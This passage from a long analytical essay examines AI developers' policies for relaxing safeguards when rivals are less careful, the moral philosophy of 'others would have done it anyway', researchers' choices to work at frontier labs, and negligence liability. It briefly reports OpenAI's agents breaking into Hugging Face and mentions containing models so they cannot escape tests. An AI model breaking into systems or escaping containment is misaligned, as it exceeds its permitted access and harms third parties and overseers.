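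A more recent disagreement shows that access to private data doesn't always settle whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, saw the unredacted report and thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by mid-July (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the report's figures, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). Anthropic can hardly be sure whether OpenAI's models have crossed the threshold if two groups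 with the same private figures can't be sure about Anthropic's.

Safeguards are even harder to see from outside. A company may keep some of them secret so that attackers can't plan around them. A competitor can send the company's model dangerous requests and count the refusals, but this won't reveal who reviews suspicious accounts or how quickly. Two companies can also get similar protection by different methods.

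The likely mistakes all benefit the company making the assessment. If it overestimates a rival's capability or underestimates the rival's safeguards, it gets permission to save money and please customers. OpenAI's clause at least requires OpenAI to share information showing that it remains more careful than the rival. Outsiders could check some of its reasoning, but only if it published enough detail about both companies.

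### Why total risk may still rise

The hardest part is showing that relaxed safeguards would not add to the total risk. Suppose the developer of Model A considers lowering its safeguards to Model B's level, so that 20% of would-be attackers get past them instead of 5%. The effect on the thousand people who try to misuse Model A depends on what they do when it refuses.

If attackers give up when A's safeguards stop them, relaxing those safeguards raises the number who get help from 50 to 200, an increase of 150. If they all turn to B instead, and each has a 20% chance of getting past its safeguards regardless of what happened with A, the number rises from 240 to 360, an increase of 120. Relaxing A's safeguards makes no difference only if the same 200 skilled people can get past B's safeguards anyway and all of them know to try.

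The justification therefore depends on how easily attackers can switch models. Williams and colleagues point out that attackers may not know which model has the weakest safeguards, and may use the most famous one. Switching to an open-weight model can take expensive hardware and technical skill. An attacker might also get more from two models with different strengths than from either alone. In that case, a second model with weak safeguards adds risk even though the first is already available.

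The argument for relaxing A's safeguards is much stronger if B's weights are public. A determined criminal with the right hardware can then remove B's safeguards, so A's refusals only stop criminals who lack the knowledge or hardware to do that, though that may still be most of them.

The reasoning about switching doesn't apply to accidents. In the table's example, if A's developer let its model misbehave as often as B's, it would add $28 million of harm, because A's customers would be using A when it misbehaved. The same is true of harm to users' mental health, since a person whom one chatbot talks into a delusion is harmed just as much even if another chatbot could have done it.

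Weaker protection of A's weights would add $27 million if B's were still secret. If B's were public, a thief would have less reason to steal A's. Google DeepMind had this situation in mind. But it depends on the two models being nearly equal in every dangerous skill, because a thief would still want A's weights if A were better at even one.

Small increases can also accumulate. Suppose a developer may release a model that adds 5% to the risk the industry already accepts, on the grounds that 5% is not a meaningful increase. If each release adds 5% to the level set by the one before, the accepted risk rises by 63% after ten releases (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63) and more than doubles after 15. Three developers that each release four models a year would make ten releases in ten months.

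The problem in this example is that the baseline moves. If every developer had to compare its new model's risk with a fixed baseline, such as the risk in 2023, the tenth release would show the full 63% increase, and someone would have to defend it.

Williams and colleagues call this gradual decline a "boiling frog" dynamic. They also describe a sudden version, in which one company drops its safeguards and several others simultaneously lower theirs to keep up. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the other developer would help a little, because it would keep OpenAI from having the weakest safeguards. But OpenAI could still lower its safeguards most of the way to the other developer's level.

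### Anthropic's policy since February 2026

Since version 3.0, a rewrite that took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has separated what the company plans to do regardless of competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote of its recommendations to the industry that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Its policy page, last updated on 2 December, lists version 3.4, from 8 July, as current.

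The separation matters little for some dangers. If a model could help people with basic scientific training make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic promises to keep its existing protections and expects to meet its own recommendations to the industry. It doesn't guarantee that it will meet them, because attackers keep adapting.

The gap between what Anthropic plans to do itself and what it recommends for the whole industry is much wider for AI that greatly speeds up AI research. Anthropic plans to log all critical development work and use AI to check the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by employees or models. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic tests of its models' behaviour, and public risk reports with outside review. But it recommends a higher standard for every frontier developer, which it doesn't promise to meet alone. Each developer would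 make a strong argument that neither a government-backed team nor malicious insiders, up to and including the chief executive, could use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe.

The policy also restricts how Anthropic may use the argument from competitors. If Anthropic decides that the industry as a whole poses a high risk, and goes ahead partly because its own models add little to that risk, it must publish how its capabilities and safeguards compare with its competitors' and how the comparison affected its decision. It must also explain the benefits of continuing and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board, must both approve the risk report.

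An appendix lists commitments that depend on competitors. Besides promising to delay if it is clearly ahead, Anthropic promises to delay if it has strong evidence that all its competitors at the same level can argue convincingly that catastrophic risk is contained, and to wait until its own protection is at least as good as theirs. It also promises to make a serious effort to match any competitor's safeguard that works significantly better than its own and would cost it no more, though it won't necessarily delay anything to do so.

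On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amendment to its stock market filing that it had met its threshold for automated AI research "based on what we expect from future models". Zinner reports that a day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, did not seem to have met the threshold. Both statements can be true because the threshold also covers progress that Anthropic only expects.

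Even if a model that meets the threshold is imminent, the appendix probably doesn't require Anthropic to delay. GPT-6.2 Astra is roughly level with Fable 5.2, so Anthropic would struggle to find clear evidence that no competitor will soon reach the same point. After a summer of break-ins, it would find it just as hard to get strong evidence that every such competitor has catastrophic risk under control. The duties to delay therefore apply if Anthropic has a comfortable lead or if everyone in the industry is careful, but not if there are several close rivals of doubtful safety, which is the situation that worries most people and the one the industry seems to be in.

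On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). It had clarified in April that it was free to pause whether or not the policy required it. The pause applies to releases, and Amodei still considers stopping development infeasible and undesirable. But the company evidently thinks that one developer's caution has some value even when its rivals are close behind.

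### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI has been tightening its safeguards even though a less careful rival has caught up with one of the leading hacking models. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it announced that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI said this called for stronger safeguards, and by then it was already rewriting the Preparedness Framework, which contains its clause on competitors.

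*Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which OpenAI published on 18 November, describes protections for each stage of a model's life. OpenAI keeps models in isolated environments during research. When its staff use the models, it tests the models' behaviour and monitors them closely, and after release it adds protection against misuse. This approach fits the breakdown of risk into several factors. A rival's open-weight model may make it less useful for OpenAI to block a hacker's request, but it doesn't make OpenAI's own agents less likely to escape a test.

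The publication of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights that same month came close to the situation OpenAI's 2025 clause describes, at least for hacking. Meeting the clause's conditions would depend on Kimi being as capable as the models OpenAI wants to protect. Matching Mythos 5, a model from June, doesn't show that Kimi also matches Astra.

Google DeepMind's safety rules now depend less on what competitors do, but they still depend on it in part. In February 2025 it wrote that whether it adopted its safety protocols might depend on whether other organisations did the same. It deleted that line in September 2025, but kept the clause on security and a statement that certain safeguards protect society "only if all relevant organisations provide similar levels of protection". That statement is too strong as a general claim, because Google's customers benefit from a well-behaved Gemini whatever Meta does.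 It may be roughly true of keeping a particular piece of knowledge from terrorists.

### Are conditional promises worth having?

The best defence of Anthropic's new policy is that its old promise was never as firm as it looked. The first version, from 2023, allowed the company to lower its safeguards in an extreme emergency. From 2024, a footnote allowed it to do so if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, acknowledged in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that people could easily have thought Anthropic had bound itself.

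GovAI thought Anthropic had three options. It could retain its promise to pause and act on it, even if that meant falling behind. It could retain the promise but use the footnote when the time came, which would have given it a reason to argue that its own contribution to risk was small even when it wasn't. Or it could drop the promise, explain why, and publish more about its risks. GovAI preferred the third option because it considered an honest account of a company's plans better than a promise the company wouldn't keep.

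Conditional promises can also help when every company would accept stricter rules if the others did, because each can commit without the risk of being the only one bound by them. This works only if the companies can check on each other, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether its conditions apply.

Anthropic's new policy requires weaker safeguards than its old one when the company is uncertain about its competitors. The old policy started from strict safeguards, which Anthropic could relax if a competitor was careless. The new policy starts from a lower level and requires Anthropic to go further only if it has clear evidence of a lead or strong evidence that its competitors are careful.

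In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments" and thought little in it would bind Anthropic beyond what the company already believed was right. That seems fair for the industry recommendations and the safety goals, which Anthropic itself says are not hard commitments. It is less fair for the procedural rules, which require Anthropic to get its board's approval and publish its reasoning, and so at least make it harder to relax the policy quietly.

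GovAI argued that a pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and might have moved governments to act. A report that calls the risk unacceptable will not have the same effect when the company releases the model anyway. GovAI said Anthropic could also have made easy promises that don't depend on anyone else, such as a minimum number of safety staff. It also criticized Anthropic for still setting its own goals, judging its own progress and deciding what to leave out of its public reports.

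Those public reports omit some of the evidence that outsiders would most want to see. Zinner notes that Anthropic withheld forecasts for its future models and said its redactions were meant to avoid helping other developers move faster. That is a legitimate concern, given how easily capabilities spread. But the evidence behind the November announcement is therefore largely private, and outsiders must take the company's word for how close it is to the point where its stricter promises might apply.

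Safety practices spread between companies too. Amodei describes a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. There is some independent support for his account. Eleven other companies adopted safety frameworks after Anthropic published the first one in 2023, and GovAI says the frameworks helped shape laws in California, New York and the European Union.

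A company whose rules others copy can also make their rules worse. GovAI worried that competitors would treat the February rewrite as permission to weaken their own promises without adopting the risk reports that came with it. If they do, the harm from Anthropic's decision will include accidents and attacks involving other companies' models.

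## Whether it is an excuse that others would have done the same

If a developer's rivals would have built an equally dangerous model within weeks and guarded it no better, holding back would have prevented nothing, but the developer could still have done wrong. Philosophers have debated this possibility since the 1970s, often using weapons research as their example.

### George and the keener chemist

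In *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), written with J. J. C. Smart, the English philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a chemist named George. George has a new doctorate, poor health and small children, and can't find a job. His wife works to support them, and the strain on the family is bad for the children. An older chemist offers to get him a post in a laboratory that does research on chemical and biological weapons. George objects to such weapons. The older chemist answers that if George refuses, the laboratory will still be there and the post will go to another young chemist who has no scruples and would pursue the research with more zeal.

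Williams made the case for George taking the job about as strong as possible. If George accepts, his family is better off and the research goes more slowly than it would under his rival. A utilitarian, who judges an act by its effect on everyone's happiness, would say that George does the right thing by accepting, so he needs no excuse. Anthropic's argument against pausing alone has the same form.

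Williams thought the utilitarian answer was wrong because it requires George to give up a conviction he has built his life around on account of what a stranger plans to do. Williams called this "an attack on his integrity". Someone who always acts on the utilitarian calculation lets other people's plans decide his own conduct, and the worse those plans are, the more he can be required to do.

Williams did not think that integrity always outweighs consequences. In a companion case, a traveller named Jim comes across soldiers who are about to shoot twenty captives, and their captain offers to free nineteen of them if Jim shoots the other himself. Williams thought the utilitarian was probably right that Jim should shoot. A company whose leaders believe that a careless rival could kill millions of people will say that its position is like Jim's. But Jim can see the captives and the rifles, whereas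 the company has only a forecast of what its rivals will do and how much harm will result.

The appeal to integrity is also better at defending people who refuse than at criticising people who accept. A chemist who never minded chemical weapons gives up no conviction by taking the job, and a company has no life to build around a conviction. To show that either does wrong, we need an argument that starts from the people who get hurt.

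### Harm that several people do together

Jonathan Glover's *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975) starts from nearly the same example. A scientist admits that his country would do better not to develop chemical weapons, but says, truthfully, that if he doesn't do the work, someone else will. Glover wrote that if this is a good defence, it is hard to think of a wrong it wouldn't cover, since someone can always be found to work as a hired killer or a police torturer. Yet he thought that anyone who judges acts mainly by their consequences would find the argument very hard to answer.

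Glover distinguished two claims that people tend to confuse: that my act makes too little difference to matter, and that it makes no difference at all. He argued against the first by imagining 100 armed bandits who raid a village where 100 people are eating lunch. Each bandit takes one villager's meal, a bowl of 100 beans. The bandits later feel some guilt, so the next week each takes one bean from every bowl instead. The villagers go just as hungry, but no bandit has taken enough from any villager for that villager to notice.

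Glover proposed a principle of divisibility to explain what has gone wrong. Where harm is a matter of degree, an act that does too little harm to notice still counts as a fraction of the noticeable harm. If it takes a hundred such acts to deprive a villager of his lunch, each act counts as taking a hundredth of a lunch. Each bandit did this to a hundred villagers, so he is responsible for taking one lunch, as he was the week before.

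Much of the harm from AI builds up in the same way. Each additional model that helps with fraud adds some fraud, and a large existing total doesn't justify its developer in treating that addition as zero. But the principle doesn't cover harms with a sharp threshold. Glover's example is an election, where one more vote for a candidate thousands ahead doesn't change who wins. The principle also doesn't answer the scientist, whose replacement would do all of his work.

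Glover thought the common reply to the scientist, "What if everyone did the same?", was less helpful than it looks. He drew on the philosopher David Lyons, who had pointed out that a fair version of the question must include all the relevant facts. We would have to ask what would happen if every qualified scientist accepted such a job whenever an equally qualified one would otherwise take it. There would be about as much weapons research as before, so the question doesn't help us judge the scientist's excuse. We can get a different answer by leaving out what other people will do, but that may lead to terrible decisions, such as a country disarming alone while its enemies keep their weapons.

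Glover thought the side effects of the choice were a more promising reason to refuse the weapons job. A scientist who turns it down can look for more useful research and campaign against weapons work without looking like a hypocrite. His refusal may also slightly change what his colleagues think of such work, whereas complaints from a disappointed applicant would not. If he takes the job intending to work slowly, he will have to deceive his employer for years, and the habit may spread to the rest of his life. Glover conceded that an obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might still have stronger reasons to accept than to refuse.

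Glover remarked that people would have noticed if someone like Bertrand Russell had acted differently from the crowd, while most of us attract no such interest. OpenAI and Anthropic are well known, so people would notice if they acted differently too. Glover also described "spirals", in which the number of people doing something influences how many others do it. When people stop buying a currency, for instance, confidence falls and still fewer buy it. Similarly, a company that joins a race makes the race look more inevitable to the next company, and it should count that among the effects of joining.

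In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) gave an answer that works even when there are no side effects. Suppose that X and Y shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. X can say that the man would have died anyway, and so can Y. If an act can be wrong only because of its own effects, then neither acted wrongly, even though together they murdered him. Parfit concluded that an act which harms nobody by itself may still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone.

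To keep innocent people out of the set, he defined it as the smallest group whose members could have spared the victim by all acting differently. X and Y are both in it, but a passer-by is not, because the victim would have been safe if X and Y had not fired, even if the passer-by had done nothing differently.

In another of Parfit's cases, X tricks a man into drinking poison that will soon kill him painfully. Y can save someone else's life, but only in a way that also kills the poisoned man immediately and painlessly. Y does so. Parfit thought that Y acts rightly and that X alone harms the man, since Y would not have killed him if X hadn't poisoned him.

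A developer that says it was forced into the race is claiming to be in Y's position. Y had no part in the poisoning and acted after the victim was already beyond help. Neither is usually true of a frontier developer, whose own progress is one reason its rivals are racing. If five companies each say the other four forced them to race, probably none of them is in Y's position.

Frank Jackson raised a good objection to Parfit in "Group Morality" (1987). In his example, everyone in a stream of traffic is driving too fast. They would all be safer at a lower speed, but any driver who slowed down alone would cause a crash. The group is acting wrongly, yet each driver is going at the right speed, given what the others are doing. So we can't infer that a person acts wrongly just from the fact that the group does.

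But stopping alone has different results in the two cases. If X lowers his gun, the victim still dies and nobody else suffers, whereas if one driver brakes, the people behind him get hurt. Parfit wrote only that an act *may* be wrong because of the set it belongs to, which leaves room for exceptions like the driver. To use this exception, a developer has to show that its withdrawal would make matters worse, not just that it would be pointless. Gan's simulations gave mixed results on whether withdrawal makes matters worse, so a developer can't take the exception for granted.

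Real developers also don't know that they are replaceable. In "Do I Make a Difference?", Kagan (2011) considered cases in which no single person's act seems to affect the outcome. Suppose a butcher orders chickens in batches of 25. Most customers who buy one change nothing, but every twenty-fifth purchase triggers an order for 25 more, so on average each purchase leads to the order of one chicken. By the same reasoning, if a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its rivals would not have developed a capability without it, it should count a tenth of the whole harm against its decision, which is still an enormous amount if the harm is a catastrophe.

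### Why the "but for" test fails

The plea that others would have done the same relies on an ordinary test of causation: an act caused a harm if the harm would not have happened but for that act. This usually works well, but it fails when an outcome is overdetermined. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, uses the example of a forest fire. Lightning strikes, and an arsonist drops a lit match. Write 1 if a thing happens and 0 if it doesn't. If either event is enough to start the fire, then

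fire = max(lightning, match)

and if the wood is so wet that it takes both,

fire = min(lightning, match)

In the wet forest, the fire needs both the match and the lightning, so removing either prevents it and both count as causes. In the dry forest, either is enough to start the fire, so by the "but for" test neither caused it, and the fire has no cause. Under this test, a second arsonist would strengthen the first one's defence. The test fails because it removes the causes one at a time, when removing all of them would have prevented the fire.

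An arsonist doesn't deserve less blame because others took part, though people who accept that all the arsonists did wrong may still think the blame is divided among them. Dividing makes sense for compensation. If a burned forest was worth $1 million, the owner should receive $1 million, and each extra person who pays reduces what the others have to pay. But if blame were divided the same way, a murderer could halve his guilt by inviting a friend to fire at the same time. The two shooters are each as guilty as a person who shoots someone alone, so the total amount of guilt is greater.

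Parfit used a rescue case to attack the same habit of dividing results by the number of people involved. Four people are needed to save 100 trapped miners. You could be one of the four, but a fifth person is ready to take your place, and you could save ten other people alone elsewhere. If you credit yourself with a quarter of the rescue, or 25 lives, you will stay with the miners and the ten will die. You should save the ten instead. Replaceability is therefore a good consideration when someone is deciding where to help. It is a much weaker excuse for X, who could have refrained from murder without making anyone worse off.

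### Measuring responsibility

Two computer scientists have proposed a number for how much each cause contributes. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, ask how many other things would have to change before the outcome depended on one person's act. If k is the smallest such number, then

degree of responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

Anyone whose act was not a cause scores 0. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, any one of the six supporters could have changed the result by voting the other way, so k is 0 and each of them scores 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, no single vote is a cause under the "but for" test, but each voter still scores 1/6, because k is 5: five other voters would have to switch before one vote became decisive.

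Suppose five AI developers each release a hacking model, and criminals use all five at once against the same power grid. Any one of the attacks would be enough to shut it down. The first developer's release would be decisive only if the other four withheld theirs, so k is 4 and the first developer scores 1/5. By the same reasoning, each of the others also scores 1/5.

Now suppose one developer invents a new training method but doesn't release its model. Four imitators copy the method and release models, and any one of their models is enough for the attack. Without the originator, none of the four models would exist, so k is 0 and the originator scores 1. For one imitator to be decisive, the other three would have to not release their models, so k is 3 and each imitator scores 1/4.

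| How the harm comes about | Originator's score | Score of each other developer |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of five developers is enough | No originator | 1/5 |
| All five developers are needed | No originator | 1 |
| One originator and any one of four imitators | 1 | 1/4 |
| Either of two originators, working separately, and any one of four imitators | 1/2 | 1/4 |

The scores in the first row add up to 1, those in the second to 5, and those in the third to 2, so they are not shares of a fixed total.

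The conclusion "not uniquely culpable" therefore fits only the first row, where nothing distinguishes any developer from the rest. In the third row, one developer stands out, at least as a cause, even though five companies took part and the imitators released the models that did the damage. The five-step argument starts from the observation that developers share their techniques, without accounting for who had a technique first. If four companies learned it from the fifth, the conclusion may be false even though the observation is true.

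The spread of reasoning models after o1 doesn't fit neatly into either row, because OpenAI was probably the indispensable originator for some months and then one of several sufficient sources. An accident like the break-in at Hugging Face fits neither row. OpenAI's own agents broke in, so OpenAI scores 1 for it regardless of what its rivals' models could do.

Misuse by a single criminal is different again, because the criminal may use just one of the available models. Chockler and Halpern discuss a similar case in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have done so a moment later. Billy's throw was not a cause, so he scores 0. Suzy scores 1 if we can imagine Billy throwing and missing. If we insist that he never misses, she scores 1/2, because we have to make one change and imagine him not throwing.

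If a criminal uses one company's model for an attack and would otherwise have used a model from any of four others, that company scores 1 or 1/5, depending on the same choice. The other four score 0 for that attack because they didn't contribute to it, though they may be just as careless. The first company can't reduce its score to 0 by pointing out that the other models were available.

The score also doesn't depend on what anyone knew. Chockler and Halpern account for knowledge with a degree of blame, the average of the responsibility scores a person thought possible before acting, weighted by how likely each seemed. In their example, only one of the ten marksmen in a firing squad has live bullets, and none of them knows which one. The marksman with live bullets has a responsibility of 1 and the others 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

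A developer that is unsure how much its rivals depend on it could do the same calculation. If it thinks it is equally likely to be the sole originator (a score of 1) or one of five sufficient sources (a score of 1/5), its degree of blame is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. Chockler and Halpern add that what a person should have known is sometimes more relevant. They mention a doctor who prescribes a drug without checking the patient's blood pressure, although the danger is well documented. A developer that never tried to find out whether its rivals were copying its work would be in a similar position.

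These numbers help show how the developers' contributions fit together, but we shouldn't treat them as moral judgements. Chockler and Halpern deliberately left out intentions and alternative actions, and thought moral judgement would need both. For example, a marksman in the firing squad who believes he has a one in ten chance of killing an innocent person, and pulls the trigger anyway, has done something much worse than a score of 1/10 suggests. The score also doesn't distinguish the only voter in a 1–0 election from one of the hundred on the winning side of a 100–99 vote, since both get 1.

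If the originator published its method to help medical research, and one of the imitators trained a model specifically to sell to criminals, the originator would still score 1 and the imitator 1/4. But hardly anyone would call the originator four times as culpable. The scores don't reflect that the imitator decided, freely and for its own reasons, to do something the originator hadn't done.

### The choices that come in between

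The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré thought that such a decision could break the link between an earlier act and the harm. In an example from their *Causation in the Law*, someone throws a lit cigarette into the bracken beside a forest and starts a fire. The fire is about to die out when a second person deliberately pours oil on it, and the forest burns down. Hart and Honoré said that only the second person caused the forest fire. They thought that a free and informed decision to take advantage of a situation normally makes the harm the work of whoever made it.

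Chockler and Halpern disagree in part. They would agree that the smoker did not cause the damage if the second person would have started a fire anyway. But if the second person got the idea from seeing the small fire, the smoker is also a cause, though perhaps with little blame, because few people would expect a stranger to turn up with oil.

On Hart and Honoré's view, a developer could say that responsibility for the harm lies with the others who copied its method, or with the criminal who stripped the safeguards from its open-weight model. This argument has some force. Moonshot's managers decided to release Kimi K3.1 Pro, and it would be odd to attribute that decision to whichever American company first trained a model to hack. But Hart and Honoré also recognised that people can be responsible for giving others the opportunity to do harm. For example, a homeowner can fairly be angry with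 a house-sitter who left the front door open, even though someone else stole the silver.

There is some tension between blaming imitators and claiming to be replaceable. A developer that calls itself replaceable treats its rivals' releases as certain because their behaviour is so predictable, but if it also blames those rivals, it is saying that they acted freely and that it shouldn't have to answer for what they did. Both can be true, since free people are often predictable. But the more confident a developer was that others would copy its work and release it carelessly, the harder it is for that developer to say that it had nothing to do with the result. Courts have their own tests for this, which sometimes differ from those philosophers use.

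The same difficulty arises within each company. Thousands of people contribute to a frontier model, including researchers, security staff, the executives who choose the launch date and the investors who pay for the chips. When so many people contribute to a decision, it is hard to say, even in principle, who is responsible for the outcome. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in a 1980 article on government officials.

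Thompson preferred to judge responsibility by what each person contributed, what they knew and whether they were free to refuse. He didn't want to place it all on the person at the top, who may have known little, or to spread it over the whole organisation, which would let every individual off. He did not accept that an official is excused merely because someone else would have done the same. If that excuse worked, it would work for nearly everyone in a large organisation, and the organisation could cause a disaster without anyone in it having done wrong.

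Christopher Kutz argued in *Complicity* (2000) that people who intentionally take part in a joint undertaking are accountable for what the group does, even if their own part made no difference. His main example is the bombing of Dresden in 1945. The raids were so large that the city would have burned just the same without any one of the airmen, but on Kutz's view each airman who knowingly did his part is still accountable for the bombing.

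That describes an engineer at Anthropic or OpenAI quite well, since she means her work to become part of the company's next model. It describes the relation between the two companies poorly, because they aren't trying to build anything together and each would presumably be glad to see the other fall behind. Parfit's principle is a better basis for holding competitors answerable for a harm they produce jointly, because it requires no common purpose and can apply even if X and Y have never met.

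### Whether to work at a frontier company

People who believe advanced AI could kill everyone, and who are good at building it, face a choice rather like George's. Some have explained their decisions publicly.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who spent about seven years at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, announced in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025) that he was going to help design the character of Anthropic's model Claude. He thought there was a double-digit percentage chance that the technology would destroy humanity's future, and that neither Anthropic nor anyone else had an adequate plan for building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He did not think the medical and economic benefits justified the risk. He thought the only viable justifications for trying to build superintelligence "appeal to the possibility that someone else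 will develop it anyways". He added that it is easy to give bad justifications of this kind, such as wanting to be part of the action.

Besides replaceability, Carlsmith considered whether Anthropic does more good than harm. He thought it probably does, because a frontier company is unusually well placed to study dangerous models, set an example and push for regulation, and these benefits seemed to him to outweigh its part in speeding up the race. He also felt worse about the industry when he imagined it without Anthropic. But he was less sure of his conclusion than he would have liked, and didn't think his decision depended on it. He wrote that someone who joins a harmful organisation will usually strengthen whatever it is doing, though a particular person's work may push the other way.

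Carlsmith also considered whether the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma. On some theories of rational choice, a company should act as it wants everyone who reasons in the same way to act, which might mean dropping out. He replied that some competitors have said, in effect, that they will continue whatever anyone else does, so their choices aren't linked to Anthropic's and Anthropic can't influence them by acting as it wants everyone to act.

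This is a reasonable answer to the decision theorists, but it doesn't answer Parfit. Y's determination to fire whatever X did does not excuse X. Carlsmith's case therefore rests on his other claim, that Anthropic makes things better, which is the same kind of claim the driver in fast traffic makes. Anthropic has a justification if that claim is true, but if it is false, its rivals' determination is not much of an excuse.

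Greg Colbourn commented that the post read "as a full justification for not working at Anthropic", followed by the opposite conclusion. That is unfair, because someone can consistently think that nobody should be building a thing and that, while people are building it, it is better for careful people to be involved. Carlsmith had also said that a time might come when Anthropic should drop out of the race, and Michael Dickens asked the harder question of what conditions would make that right. Anyone who justifies taking part by the circumstances should be able to say which change in the circumstances would make them stop. Carlsmith may also have compared the job with the wrong alternative, since a person who turns it down could spend those years campaigning for an international agreement to restrain all the companies at once.

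*Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a much simpler answer to whether they should work at a frontier laboratory. It is "always 'No'", because the author thinks such laboratories mainly produce research that speeds up dangerous capabilities. This reason applies more clearly to an engineer who makes training faster than to one who looks for ways to detect a deceptive model, although safety research can also make a product easier to sell.

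For an ordinary engineer, being replaceable is a weaker excuse than it first appears. Williams stipulated that George's rival would be more effective at the harmful work, but a company normally offers the job to the candidate it thinks will be most useful. If she declines, it gets its second choice, who is probably a little worse. If she accepts, the second choice may go to a competitor, and then the industry has both of them. Some people are barely replaceable. A few small teams made some of the field's most important advances, often by pursuing ideas that were unpopular at the time.

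In October 2026, Bengio called on researchers who put safety first to leave the frontier companies. He wrote that he was not judging those who stay and that they have real reasons to, above all access to information and resources that the public doesn't have. But he thought that safety work inside the companies was not slowing the race enough, partly because it can conflict with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He rejected the argument that the United States must get to self-improving AI before China, and each American company's claim that it alone would use the technology morally. He wrote that, on the evidence, none of the companies and neither country is prepared to build AI safely.

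Bengio also used the letter to recruit for LawZero, the non-profit laboratory he founded in Montreal, writing that it lacks time "and people like you". Researchers who accept his criticism of the companies could still doubt that LawZero will produce a safe alternative before the companies produce something dangerous. But Williams left George with a choice between weapons work and no work, while a safety researcher in 2026 has other places to go. The Canadian and German governments had just committed more than $200 million to LawZero.

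His letter quotes Jacob Coxon on why colleagues at Anthropic stayed. Coxon described an "atmosphere of almost resignation", in which people had accepted that the race was happening and thought the best they could do was make their own work as safe as possible. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, Coxon had worked for three years on how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic.

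This kind of fatalism tends to be self-fulfilling. If several hundred researchers each stay because the others will, the race continues partly because they all expect it to, even though each may be right that leaving on their own would change little. Glover would call this a spiral. It can also run in the other direction, since every well-known researcher who leaves makes it easier for the next one to leave. That is presumably why Bengio addressed his letter to all of them together.

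Some critics object to the special standing that safety-minded people often give Anthropic. They see no principle that would permit Anthropic to build a technology that might kill everyone but forbid others to do so. Every company can say that it is the most responsible, and several do. If companies may build the technology whenever they sincerely believe their rivals are worse, they will all build it.

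A defender of Anthropic can reply that the principle is to reduce the danger, and that the company that reduces it most has the best claim to take part. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 30% if a careless company is the first to build superintelligence and 15% if a careful one is. How much the careful company reduces the risk by competing depends on how likely it is to win. If it has a one in three chance of being first, the overall risk falls only to 25%. If its entry also makes everyone hurry, and this raises both risks by a fifth, to 36% and 18%, the overall risk is 30%, the same as if it had stayed out.

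These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. Slightly different guesses would make the careful company's participation look clearly good or clearly bad. The people making the estimate are mostly those who would have to give up their work and their shares if it came out against participating, so outsiders have reason to be suspicious when it favours carrying on. The calculation also leaves out what happens after the first company succeeds, when its rivals may build the same thing anyway.

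Even a favourable estimate might not be enough. Defenders sometimes compare the careful company to a surgeon who performs a dangerous operation on a patient who would otherwise die. The comparison holds for the odds, because a surgeon can be right to operate despite a serious chance of killing the patient. But surgeons ask for consent first, and a surgeon who operated on an unwilling patient could not defend himself by saying that a clumsier colleague had been about to do the same. Nobody has asked the people who would die in an AI catastrophe. Carlsmith accepts something close to this, writing in the same post that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on every living human.

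## Legal liability when the harm comes through another developer's model

As a rule, nobody can sue an AI developer just for taking part in a dangerous race. A plaintiff must have been harmed and must show that the law makes that particular company liable. The usual claim is negligence, the broadest part of tort law, which deals with civil wrongs between private parties. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan concluded that ordinary negligence was the only kind of tort liability that clearly applied to AI developers under existing American law.

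Suppose a criminal uses a model to shut down a hospital's computers and a patient dies. To win a lawsuit, the family must show that the developer owed the patient a duty of reasonable care and breached it by being less careful than a reasonable company would have been. They must also show that the breach caused the death, which means that the patient would otherwise have lived and that an attack like this was one of the dangers that made the conduct careless. They must also have suffered damage of a kind that the law compensates.

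Lawyers often explain breach with a formula that the American judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, in a case about a drifting barge. A company should have taken a precaution if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, L is the size of the loss, and P is how much the precaution would have reduced the chance of that loss. If stricter customer checks cost $2 million a year and cut the yearly chance of a $100 million attack from 8% to 3%, they are worth $5 million, and a developer that skips them is careless.

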